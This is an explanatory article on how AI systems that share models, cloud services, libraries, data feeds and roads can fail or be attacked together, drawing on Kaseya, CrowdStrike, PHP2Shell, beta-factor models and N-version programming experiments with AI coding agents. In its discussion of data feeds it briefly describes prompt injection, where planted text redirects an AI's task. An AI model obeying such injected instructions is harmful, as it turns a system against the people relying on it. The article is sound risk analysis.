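# Safety when many AI systems share infrastructure and can be attacked as one system

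## What does it mean to attack many AI systems as one?

AI systems that look separate to their users often depend on the same model, software, cloud provider or road, so one flaw or attack can disable many of them at once. This has already happened in ordinary computing. In July 2021, supermarkets in Sweden closed after a cyberattack on an IT services provider in Florida, according to the World Economic Forum's *Systemic Cybersecurity Risk and role of the Global Community* (2022). The provider was Kaseya, and *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the criminals infected between 800 and 1,500 businesses through its IT management tool.

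Kaseya's tool was a *shared dependency*, a component, service or resource that several systems need in order to work. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust. The flaw in the tool was a *correlated vulnerability*, a weakness that makes several systems likely to fail or be compromised together. The *systemic attack surface* is all the points at which one attack can harm many systems at once. A *monoculture* is a population of systems that all run the same software or model. The term comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop of a single variety.

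Companies build many AI products on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that one developer trains and many others use. Some of these products only answer questions. Others are *AI agents*, which take actions through software tools or machines, such as editing a database or driving a car. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe as a group, because agents on similar models can fail on the same input and one agent can build on another's mistake. Their paper covers agents inside a single organisation and deals mostly with unreliability rather than sabotage. The problem can therefore arise without an attacker or a worldwide network, though both make it worse.

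### The layers that AI systems share

Two rival firms might each run self-driving delivery vans and an AI agent that talks to customers. Even if the firms share no staff, offices or in-house code, they may still have a great deal in common.

Two firms may rent the same foundation model, in which case their customer agents have the same blind spots, even under different product names. The model in turn depends on software libraries, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, and firms can share a library without knowing it. Log4j, a record-keeping utility, was in millions and perhaps billions of devices when Chinese researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in November 2021. Its volunteer maintainers took two weeks to release a fix, by which time attacks had begun, and two more fixes had to follow. Many organisations struggled even to find their copies, Forscey and colleagues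 note, because Log4j was often buried under layers of other software.

Few firms run a large model on their own machines. Most use one through an *API*, the interface through which one program uses another's service over a network. When the API stops working, every customer's product stops too, even if the customer's own software has no faults. The API in turn runs on computers rented from a cloud company. Welburn (2020), in *Systemic cyber risks*, observed that Zoom, Slack, DoorDash and Disney+, which seem to have little in common, all used Amazon's cloud. Welburn and colleagues at the research institute RAND had also modelled what would happen to the US economy if each of its thousand largest firms in turn suffered a sudden loss. Amazon ranked first, above every bank.

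Systems can also depend on the same network services. Computers find each other through the Domain Name System, which translates a website's name into a numerical address. In 2016, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that provided this service, with traffic. Users lost access to Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other sites, although nobody had attacked those companies' own machines.

Data feeds are easier to overlook. Many AI systems read the same maps, prices, weather reports and web pages, so a wrong value misleads them all. Language models can also treat text in a feed as a command. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material an AI reads so that the AI follows the attacker's instructions. An attacker can therefore use a feed to change a system's task, as well as to give it wrong data.

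The vans also share the road, which engineers cannot duplicate as a backup. An automated vehicle that cannot safely continue enters a *minimal risk condition*, which is often a stop. One stopped van is a nuisance, but if enough vehicles stop, traffic can reach *percolation*, the point at which scattered blockages suddenly join up and cut the network apart. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, would class this as a geographic dependency, in which two systems with no functional link can still harm each other because they occupy the same place.

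The last layer is the human staff who often help when an automated system is unsure. There are only enough of them for an ordinary day, when few systems need help at once. In a shared failure, all the systems need help at the same time, and the failure can also keep staff from reaching them. During Facebook's six-hour outage in October 2021, the network failure that cut off users also kept the company's engineers from reaching the broken systems, even in person.

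These layers can depend on one another. Lewis and Petit call dependence on a direct supplier first-order, and dependence on whatever that supplier needs second-order. A delivery firm that buys from a model developer may not know whose data centre the developer uses, or which substation powers it. Sometimes the dependence is mutual. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as increasingly essential to running the electricity grid and communications networks, while AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. In August 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, arguing in part that one attack on it could cascade across industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

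### Common cause, cascade and contagion

Many systems can go down together in ways that look alike from outside and call for different remedies.

In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together because of a single cause, not because one failure triggers another. For example, a storm brings down the only power line into a street, and every house loses power. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lectures on reliability engineering, Rausand and Lundteigen divide such a cause into a root cause (the storm) and a coupling factor, the common property that exposes several items to it (the single line). Their examples of coupling factors include having the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. This division is useful because people can reduce coupling, for example by installing a second power line, even when they can't eliminate root causes such as storms or programming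 errors.

A *cascade* is a failure that shifts load or losses onto other systems, which then fail in turn. When a lane closes on a busy road, for example, drivers divert to the side streets until those jam too. The same thing happens on a far larger scale in electricity grids, where each failure weakens the system and makes the next more likely, as Dobson explains in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*. Bondank and Chester describe a blackout that cut power to around 50 million people on an abnormally hot summer day. It surprised the grid's managers, and a task force had to work out the causes afterwards.

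*Contagion* is the spread of a compromise from one system to the next through communication between them. The computer worm SQL Slammer spread this way in 2003 and infected tens of thousands of machines. Not all writers on cyber risk use the word this way. Forscey and colleagues apply it to identical copies of a component failing at nearly the same time, which an engineer would call a common-cause failure.

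Real incidents can mix the mechanisms. Welburn gives WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, as the best example of a common cause because it exploited the same Windows flaw on many machines. But WannaCry also copied itself from machine to machine, which is how it compromised over 230,000 systems within a day. This contagion depended on the common flaw, but it made the attack much faster. Welburn's example of a cascade is the attack on Dyn, because the failure passed from a supplier to its customers. It could also count as a common cause, because all the websites went offline for the same reason and none of them caused another to fail.

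The labels matter mainly because each implies a different defence. Variety helps against a common cause. Spare capacity helps against a cascade, as does a *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically halts activity when it passes a set limit. *Compartmentalisation*, dividing a system so that a breach or fault in one part cannot reach the rest, helps against contagion.

### What an attacker adds to a fault

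An accident and an attack can spread through a system along the same path. Facebook's 2021 outage began when someone entered a wrong command during routine maintenance. A bug in the auditing software let the command run, and the company's servers stopped announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet. In the 2016 attack on Dyn, criminals flooded the company's servers with traffic. In both cases, people couldn't find websites because the naming layer had failed. Dobson therefore treats attacks and accidents together, and describes a cascade as the main way either one starts small and becomes a widespread failure.

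Unlike a random fault, an attacker can choose when and where to strike. Suppose a service is indispensable for only one hour in every hundred. A random fault has a 1% chance of landing in that hour, while an attacker who is able to strike at all can wait for it. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham distinguish programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, from programming Satan's, where an opponent makes them go subtly wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Faults also hit important and unimportant components alike, whereas an attacker seeking widespread damage will look for the component on which most others depend. Forscey and colleagues add that a patient attacker can turn an improbable chain of events into a near certainty.

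Accident records therefore give a decent idea of how far damage can spread once it starts, but they are a poor guide to how often someone will start it on purpose. There is also reason not to overstate the threat of deliberate attacks. Forscey and colleagues judged in 2022 that no cyber event had come close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, and that most adversaries had shown no intention of causing harm on that scale. They also thought such intentions could change quickly.

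### One hundred services and one component

Suppose that 100 AI services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, an average of one fails per year. About 37% of years have no failures, and about 37% have exactly one. The chance that ten or more services fail in the same year is roughly one in 13 million.

Suppose instead that all 100 services depend on a single component with a 1% chance of failing each year, and that nothing else can go wrong. The expected number of service failures per year is still 0.01 × 100 = 1, but no year has exactly one. In 99 years out of 100 nothing fails, and in the other year all 100 services fail together. Someone who tracks only the average will see no difference between the two cases, and neither will the owner of a single service, whose risk is 1% in both.

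The example gives shared and independent components the same 1% failure rate, but a big cloud provider is probably better at security than most of its customers. If the shared component failed in only 0.2% of years, the expected number of failures would drop from one to 0.2. The chance of losing everything at once would still be 0.2%, compared with practically zero for independent services. Welburn compares cloud services to the bundled mortgage securities of the 2008 crisis, which lowered the risk from small shocks but raised the risk from large ones that struck many mortgages at once. The old argument over software monocultures is mainly about whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

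Most real systems lie somewhere between full independence and full dependence. The usual tool for the middle ground is the *beta-factor model*, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, when the nuclear industry was learning that its backup equipment could fail along with the equipment it backed up. The model splits the failure rate λ of each unit into an independent part and a shared part:

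λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β (beta) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. When yearly probabilities are small, the probability of failure can be split in the same proportion. If β is 10%, each service's 1% yearly risk consists of 0.9% from its own causes and 0.1% from a shared cause. The chance that all 100 services fail together is then about 0.1% a year. This is a tenth of the risk in the single-component case, but about 13,000 times the chance of ten or more independent failures in one year.

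Beta explains why spare copies often improve reliability less than expected. If copies of a service fail independently, each with a 1% chance, two both fail with a chance of 0.01%, and three all fail with a chance of 0.0001%. With β at 10%, two copies both fail with a chance of about 0.11%, and a third copy lowers this only to 0.10%. The shared term, β times the failure probability, stays the same however many copies are added. Engineers can reduce it only by making the shared cause rarer or separating the copies more thoroughly.

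The model's weak point is the value of β. Engineers estimate it from operating data if they have any, and otherwise from judgement and checklists. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the model became the usual choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The standard's checklist has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the units that do the computing, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The 10% used above is the top of an industrial range, not a measurement of AI services. But the conclusion does not depend on it. At a β of 0.5%, the chance that all 100 services fail together is still one in 20,000 a year, hundreds of times the chance of ten independent failures.

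Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that a shared cause always takes down every unit, but a flaw in an AI model may affect only the products that use it in a certain way. It also assumes that shared causes occur randomly at a steady rate, which attacks do not. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in digital control systems, where identical copies of a program can contain the same mistake. Such copies tend to fail in the same way when given the same bad input, so β may be far above 10% for that kind of failure.

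### How much rests on a few models

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with help from over 100 experts, gives the fullest official statement of the problem. It describes widespread reliance on a small number of models as a source of single points of failure. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and affect billions of people. A fault in one of them can reach every application that depends on it, and a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once.

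Bengio and colleagues give reasons why this is hard to manage. Developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model supports, so nobody can fully test it for all those uses in advance. Repairing a model after release disrupts the services already running on it. Buying from a second developer may help less than a customer expects, because separately built models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. In terms of the beta-factor model, Bengio and colleagues are saying that β for AI products is well above zero, and perhaps above zero even between competitors, though they do not estimate it.

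## Does running the same software make everyone less safe?

Shared software can make a joint failure more likely without making individual users less safe. People on both sides of the software monoculture debate have often treated these two risks as the same. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England saw the same distinction between individual and joint risk in banking, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets and make them more stable*.

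### The comparison with crops

Irish farmers in the 1840s planted a single variety of potato, and a rot destroyed it. South American growers, by contrast, had hundreds of varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, calls the Irish famine perhaps the best-known monoculture disaster. Dash (2006) recounts in *Monoculture Considered Harmful* that John Quarterman compared the internet in 2002 to the cotton fields of the American South, which a small beetle, the boll weevil, devastated in the early twentieth century.

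Schneier and Quarterman were two of the seven security specialists who turned the comparison against Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every large program contains flaws that its makers haven't found.
2. Identical copies of a program contain identical flaws.
3. Computers on the internet can reach each other, so an attack that works on one copy can quickly reach the others.
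4. Most of the world's computers run Microsoft's operating systems.

So one attack can hit most of the world's computers at once. Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft protected its monopoly by tying its products together so that customers would find it hard to leave. They said this preserved the monoculture and gave Windows more flaws by making it more complex.

Recent worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, made all this easy to believe. In July 2001, Code Red infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in less than 14 hours. SQL Slammer spread much faster in January 2003. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90% of the machines it could infect. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited six months before the attack. Blaster struck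 Windows in August 2003, weeks before the seven specialists published.

The problem is older than Microsoft's dominance. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet by a rough contemporary guess. It could run on only two makes of computer, both using versions of the Unix operating system. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who analyzed the worm at MIT, pointed out that most machines on the network had never been in danger. They compared the protection provided by this mix of systems to genetic diversity.

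Geer and colleagues wanted governments to keep any one operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the technical details that rivals needed to make compatible products, and offer its office software on competing systems. Both sides had interests at stake. The trade association that published the paper had Microsoft's rivals among its members, and Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake after the paper appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

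### What the objections defeat

Schneier, one of the seven authors, later raised some of the best objections. In 2010 he still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he had come to see three flaws in the original case.

Computers with the same operating system differ from one another more than potatoes do. The Storm worm, which Schneier describes as particularly virulent, infected between one and ten million of its more than one billion possible victims, or at most 1%. The rest had updated antivirus software, sat behind a firewall, or differed in some other way that mattered. This is good evidence against the claim that one flaw will bring down every copy, but not against the weaker claim that more machines fail together when they share software. It even supports the weaker claim to a degree, because the other machines were protected partly by variety in their settings and surroundings.

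Variety also costs money. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who know both, and Schneier argues that one system run by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. This seems right as advice to a single company, but it is a weaker argument against the 2003 proposal, because a society can have variety without any company running two systems. One hospital can run Windows throughout while the next runs Linux. The problem then is files and programs that don't work together. In a 2002 letter quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), two biologists wrote that the predominance of one operating system had improved the sharing of data and had also helped viruses spread.

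Buyers who consider only their own interests will choose less variety in software than would be best for everyone. A hospital that picks the most popular system gets the benefits itself, such as cheap training and a large choice of programs. Most of the added risk of a joint failure falls on others, such as patients who find the neighbouring hospitals shut as well. This is an argument for some kind of public action, though not for any particular limit.

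Schneier's last objection is that two systems are too few. Nature's protection comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes, so an industry that moves from one operating system to two gets very little of it. A second system can even do harm, because an intruder who needs only one way into a network now has two sets of flaws to try. A company is worse off if it runs both systems on one network and a break-in through either exposes everything. If the systems belong to separate companies with separate networks, a flaw in one doesn't affect the other. The objection therefore counts against variety inside a network but not against variety between organisations. It also counts against a limit of one half, because an attack that stopped half of a country's hospitals would still be a catastrophe.

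Using less common software also gives little protection on its own, because it helps only while attackers ignore that software. In March 2004 the Witty worm infected about 12,000 machines, nearly all it could reach, in roughly 45 minutes. All of them ran firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems, and the worm exploited a flaw in those products. Colleen Shannon and David Moore, who tracked the worm, concluded that attackers could now exploit even small populations of machines.

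The remaining objection is that popular products are checked for flaws more, and a single fix then serves everyone. A flaw in an obscure program may stay there for decades because nobody has reason to look. But popularity also draws attackers, who get more victims for the same work. It isn't obvious in advance whether attackers or defenders gain more, but the PHP flaws of 2026 offer a test.

### Attacks that uniformity helps to stop

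The crop comparison covers only one kind of threat, a disease that exploits an inherited weakness, but computers face other kinds too. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider divide attacks by what they exploit. Configuration attacks exploit bad settings, such as a factory password that nobody changed. Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the program. Trust attacks exploit the misplaced confidence that one computer or person has in another.

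Uniformity helps against configuration attacks. If everyone runs the same system, experts can work out safe settings once and share them, whereas an administrator who looks after five different systems will probably get one of them wrong. Variety does little against trust attacks, because someone with a stolen password can log in whatever software is running. Birman and Schneider accept that identical copies are a danger in technology attacks, and they propose keeping the common product but varying the copies automatically.

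Microsoft was already doing this. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would put parts of its code at different places in memory on different computers. An attack that relies on finding something at a known place may then take over one machine but crash the next. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He had a point, since Microsoft had accepted that identical copies were a risk. But its remedy was nearly the opposite of what he had proposed, because it made the monoculture safer and left it in place. Schneider and Lala (2009), introducing the journal issue that carried Birman and Schneider's article, recommend such automatic diversity because it makes it hard for one piece of malicious software to cause havoc everywhere.

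Scrambling changes where the code sits but not what it does, so a mistake in the program's logic remains in every copy.

Schneier's point about hidden variety is weaker for AI systems, because customers who rent the same version of a foundation model through an API are all using the same model in the developer's data centres. Two Windows computers differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, while these customers differ only in the instructions, data and safeguards they add. The case for a single fix is stronger, because the developer can change the model for everyone without waiting for customers to install anything, although such a change can disrupt the services built on it. A model has no ready equivalent of scrambled memory. Training a second one from scratch produces different internals, but separately built models can still make the same errors.

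### CrowdStrike: when the protection failed

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, but airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost their systems within hours. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of intrusion. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules so it can recognise new attacks. According to the company's own analysis, the rules in this update called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory outside its proper range, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because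 the rules in those tests accepted anything in the twenty-first place. A fault in a separate checking program then let the update through. CrowdStrike sent it to every customer at once, without trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing every time they started, before they could receive the correction. Staff had to go to each of these computers, start it in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. The company reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the file was released.

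The 8.5 million machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they carried a large fraction of essential services because Falcon's customers were mostly large organisations on which many others depend. The Storm worm reached at most about the same share of computers, and Schneier found its limited reach reassuring. The CrowdStrike failure suggests that the share of the world's computers affected is the wrong measure of the danger.

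The event also supports the premises of the case made in 2003, because identical copies did contain an identical flaw. Macs and Linux machines kept working because the update was only for Windows, and Windows computers with a different security product kept working too. But the proposed remedy, a limit on the share of any one operating system, would not have helped much. It would not have covered the security software running on top, and CrowdStrike's share of its own market was far below half anyway.

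Birman and Schneider's remedy would not have helped either, because scrambling the memory layout could not supply the missing piece of information. Advice to keep one product and have experts protect it doesn't help when the experts' own update is at fault. Central updating is attractive because it is fast, but that speed also sent the faulty update to millions of machines before anyone could stop it. CrowdStrike released updates quickly because attackers move fast, and a customer who waits a week for new rules goes a week without their protection. Releasing updates in stages is slower but gives the company a chance to notice a bad one before it reaches every customer.

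### PHP: one fix and millions of installations

The software that runs the programming language PHP powers some 70% of websites. In October 2026, the project that maintains this software fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The flaws had been in the software for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

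The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes why one security fix was delayed. In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a developer noticed signs of another. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or requiring changes from add-on makers. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. Few people understood that part of the program well enough to help, and they had other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

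AI tools ended the delay in repairing the PHP problem found in 2024. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP in a programme backed by OpenAI, reported a working way to take over servers through the problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it two weeks later. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top priority, with staff working through weekends.

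This history partly supports the objection about scrutiny. PHP's importance had brought it a publicly funded audit and help from AI companies that few obscure programs would get. But this attention did not ensure a repair, which for two years lacked a decision and people to carry it out. More scrutiny also made more work for the team. From July to mid-October, it published 15 flaws and worked through over 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Two groups also found the same cause on the same day, which is worrying. If defenders with AI tools can find a flaw independently, attackers probably can too, and keeping it secret gives defenders less time than it used to.

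Suppliers planned to prepare fixes in secret and publish them together on 21 October. The plan held until the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. One supplier, Chainguard, had shipped fixes to its customers before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't hold up and that shipping early was wrong. Amazon did record an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the official fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

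The PHP fixes came out on 21 October in four versions. InfoQ reports that many operators spent that day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Log4j had caused the same trouble in 2021. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Attempts at mass exploitation began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

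For some days it was unclear whether any of the attempts had succeeded. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaws to its list of actively exploited flaws and gave civilian agencies until that Thursday to update. But CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, as Greig (2026) notes in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. The first solid evidence of a successful attack came from researchers at the AI company Perplexity, who saw an attacker take control of their decoy servers, according to Jones (2026) in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*.

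A real intrusion came to light on 28 October. The Israeli security firm Dream found that attackers possibly linked to China had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 25 October. The attackers also stole login credentials from an environment affiliated with the US government, which contained three of the servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Traces on the attackers' own machines suggested that they had used AI tools. They again got in through a defensive product, this time one vendor's firewall software, which all 25 servers ran.

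Twenty-five servers is a tiny number compared with 70% of the world's websites. One reason is the hidden variety that Schneier described. Dream's researchers found that the attackers had written their code specifically for that one firewall, which suggests that no single attack worked on all the millions of servers that shared the flaw. The fast response surely helped too. Whittaker judged that it had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The count of confirmed victims can't settle that, because we would expect a low count whether the flaw was hard to exploit or the defence worked. The count also includes only known intrusions, and attackers who steal credentials quietly may take months to find.

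PHP's maintainers could write one fix for everyone, but they couldn't install it on other people's servers. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found that about three in four of the PHP services that disclose their version run version 8.1 or older. Those versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The figure may overstate the danger, because careful operators often hide their version number and some suppliers fix old versions themselves without changing the number. Even so, the idea of a single fix for everyone fits a service that its owner updates centrally much better than software that strangers installed years ago and forgot. PHP also needed another fix after the one in October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw had reopened the same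 line of attack.

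## Do separately built AI models fail on the same inputs?

Separately built AI models fail on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. The size of the effect depends on the models and the task, and a few pairs look nearly independent. Engineers found the same problem among human programmers decades ago, and their theory explains much of what researchers now find in AI.

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* as a way to make software safer. Several teams write the same program from the same written requirements, without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes, because voting, like keeping spare copies, helps much less when the versions fail together.

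### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of an anti-missile program. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and all 27 then ran on the same million random inputs.

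Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Having the programs written at two universities didn't help, because the shared faults appeared at both.

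About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the same parts of geometry and numerical analysis. They didn't blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

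Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what it had done. One fair criticism was that the programmers were students, not professionals, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

A better objection is that the task itself tends to make versions fail together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the anti-missile program joins many conditions with "or", so when any one condition is true, a mistake about the others doesn't change the result. Mistakes in different versions therefore tend to be hidden or exposed on the same inputs, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Bishop thought the task might be close to a worst case. But in later experiments on tasks with little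 of this masking, versions still failed together more often than independent ones would. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, a vote among three still failed a quarter as often as a single version on average. In a later flight-control experiment, where the programs were better and shared fewer faults, the vote failed about a thirteenth as often.

### The arithmetic of difficult inputs

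*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that we should expect programs to sometimes fail on the same inputs even when the people who wrote them never spoke to each other.

Take any input, and let θ (theta) be the fraction of all the programmers we might have hired whose programs would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programmers at random. Because they work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that particular input is θ × θ. To get the overall chance, we average over all the inputs the programs will meet:

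Chance that one program fails = E[θ]

Chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. If the programs failed independently, both would fail with probability (E[θ])². Because the variance is never negative, the true probability is at least this high, and it is higher unless every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens.

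Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each of two versions fails on a random half of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, and both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%, so they fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. Half of each version's failures coincide with a failure of the other. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 50%, compared with 10% at the top of the industrial range.

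A vote among three versions does even worse in this example. Each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and so does the majority. The vote therefore fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same rate as a single program, so the two extra programs don't improve reliability. If 30% of programmers failed on a hard input, the majority of three would fail on it about 22% of the time, but if 60% failed, the majority would fail about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, no worse than using a single version as long as no input causes more than half of the versions to fail.

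In their hypothetical example, separately written programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes 17 because some failures are shared.

### Variety on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens when the versions come from different methods, such as different design techniques, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. If θA is an input's difficulty under method A and θB its difficulty under method B, then:

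Chance that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the example above, suppose that each method has trouble with 1% of inputs. If the methods have no difficult inputs in common, the two versions never fail together. If half of the difficult inputs are the same, both versions fail on 0.125% of inputs, which is 50 times the rate expected if they failed independently. For the versions to fail together less often than independent ones would, fewer than one in 100 of the inputs that are hard for one method can be hard for the other, which would be hard to achieve with two methods for solving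 the same problem.

Separately built programs can, however, have faults that never coincide. Bishop describes a nuclear safety project in which two programs had faults in similar functions that returned yes or no. When one program was wrong, it always returned yes, and when the other was wrong, it always returned no, so they could never both be wrong on the same input. Nobody had planned this, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for planning it in a system where two out of three versions must agree, at least without assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

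Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software variety is worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used differently written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programmers apart would also have restricted their conversations with system engineers, which catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one make of processor. As of 2001, no catastrophic failures from software design faults had been reported in safety-critical systems with differently written programs, but there wasn't enough evidence to say how much variety had contributed.

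### AI agents take the same test

Cost was always the main practical objection to N-version programming, and AI has nearly removed it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five AI coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents used 23 models between them, and each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Of the 21 attempts that failed, 12 never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

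The 48 accepted programs then ran on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 written with Codex. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Mixing agent systems hardly helped, since the failures matched exactly in 55% of pairs from different systems, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

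Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a few hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two of the 15 conditions ask about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. This part of the specification is clear but hard, and the agents got the geometry wrong, much as the students had. Another fault came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers once the computer rounds the numbers.

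Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

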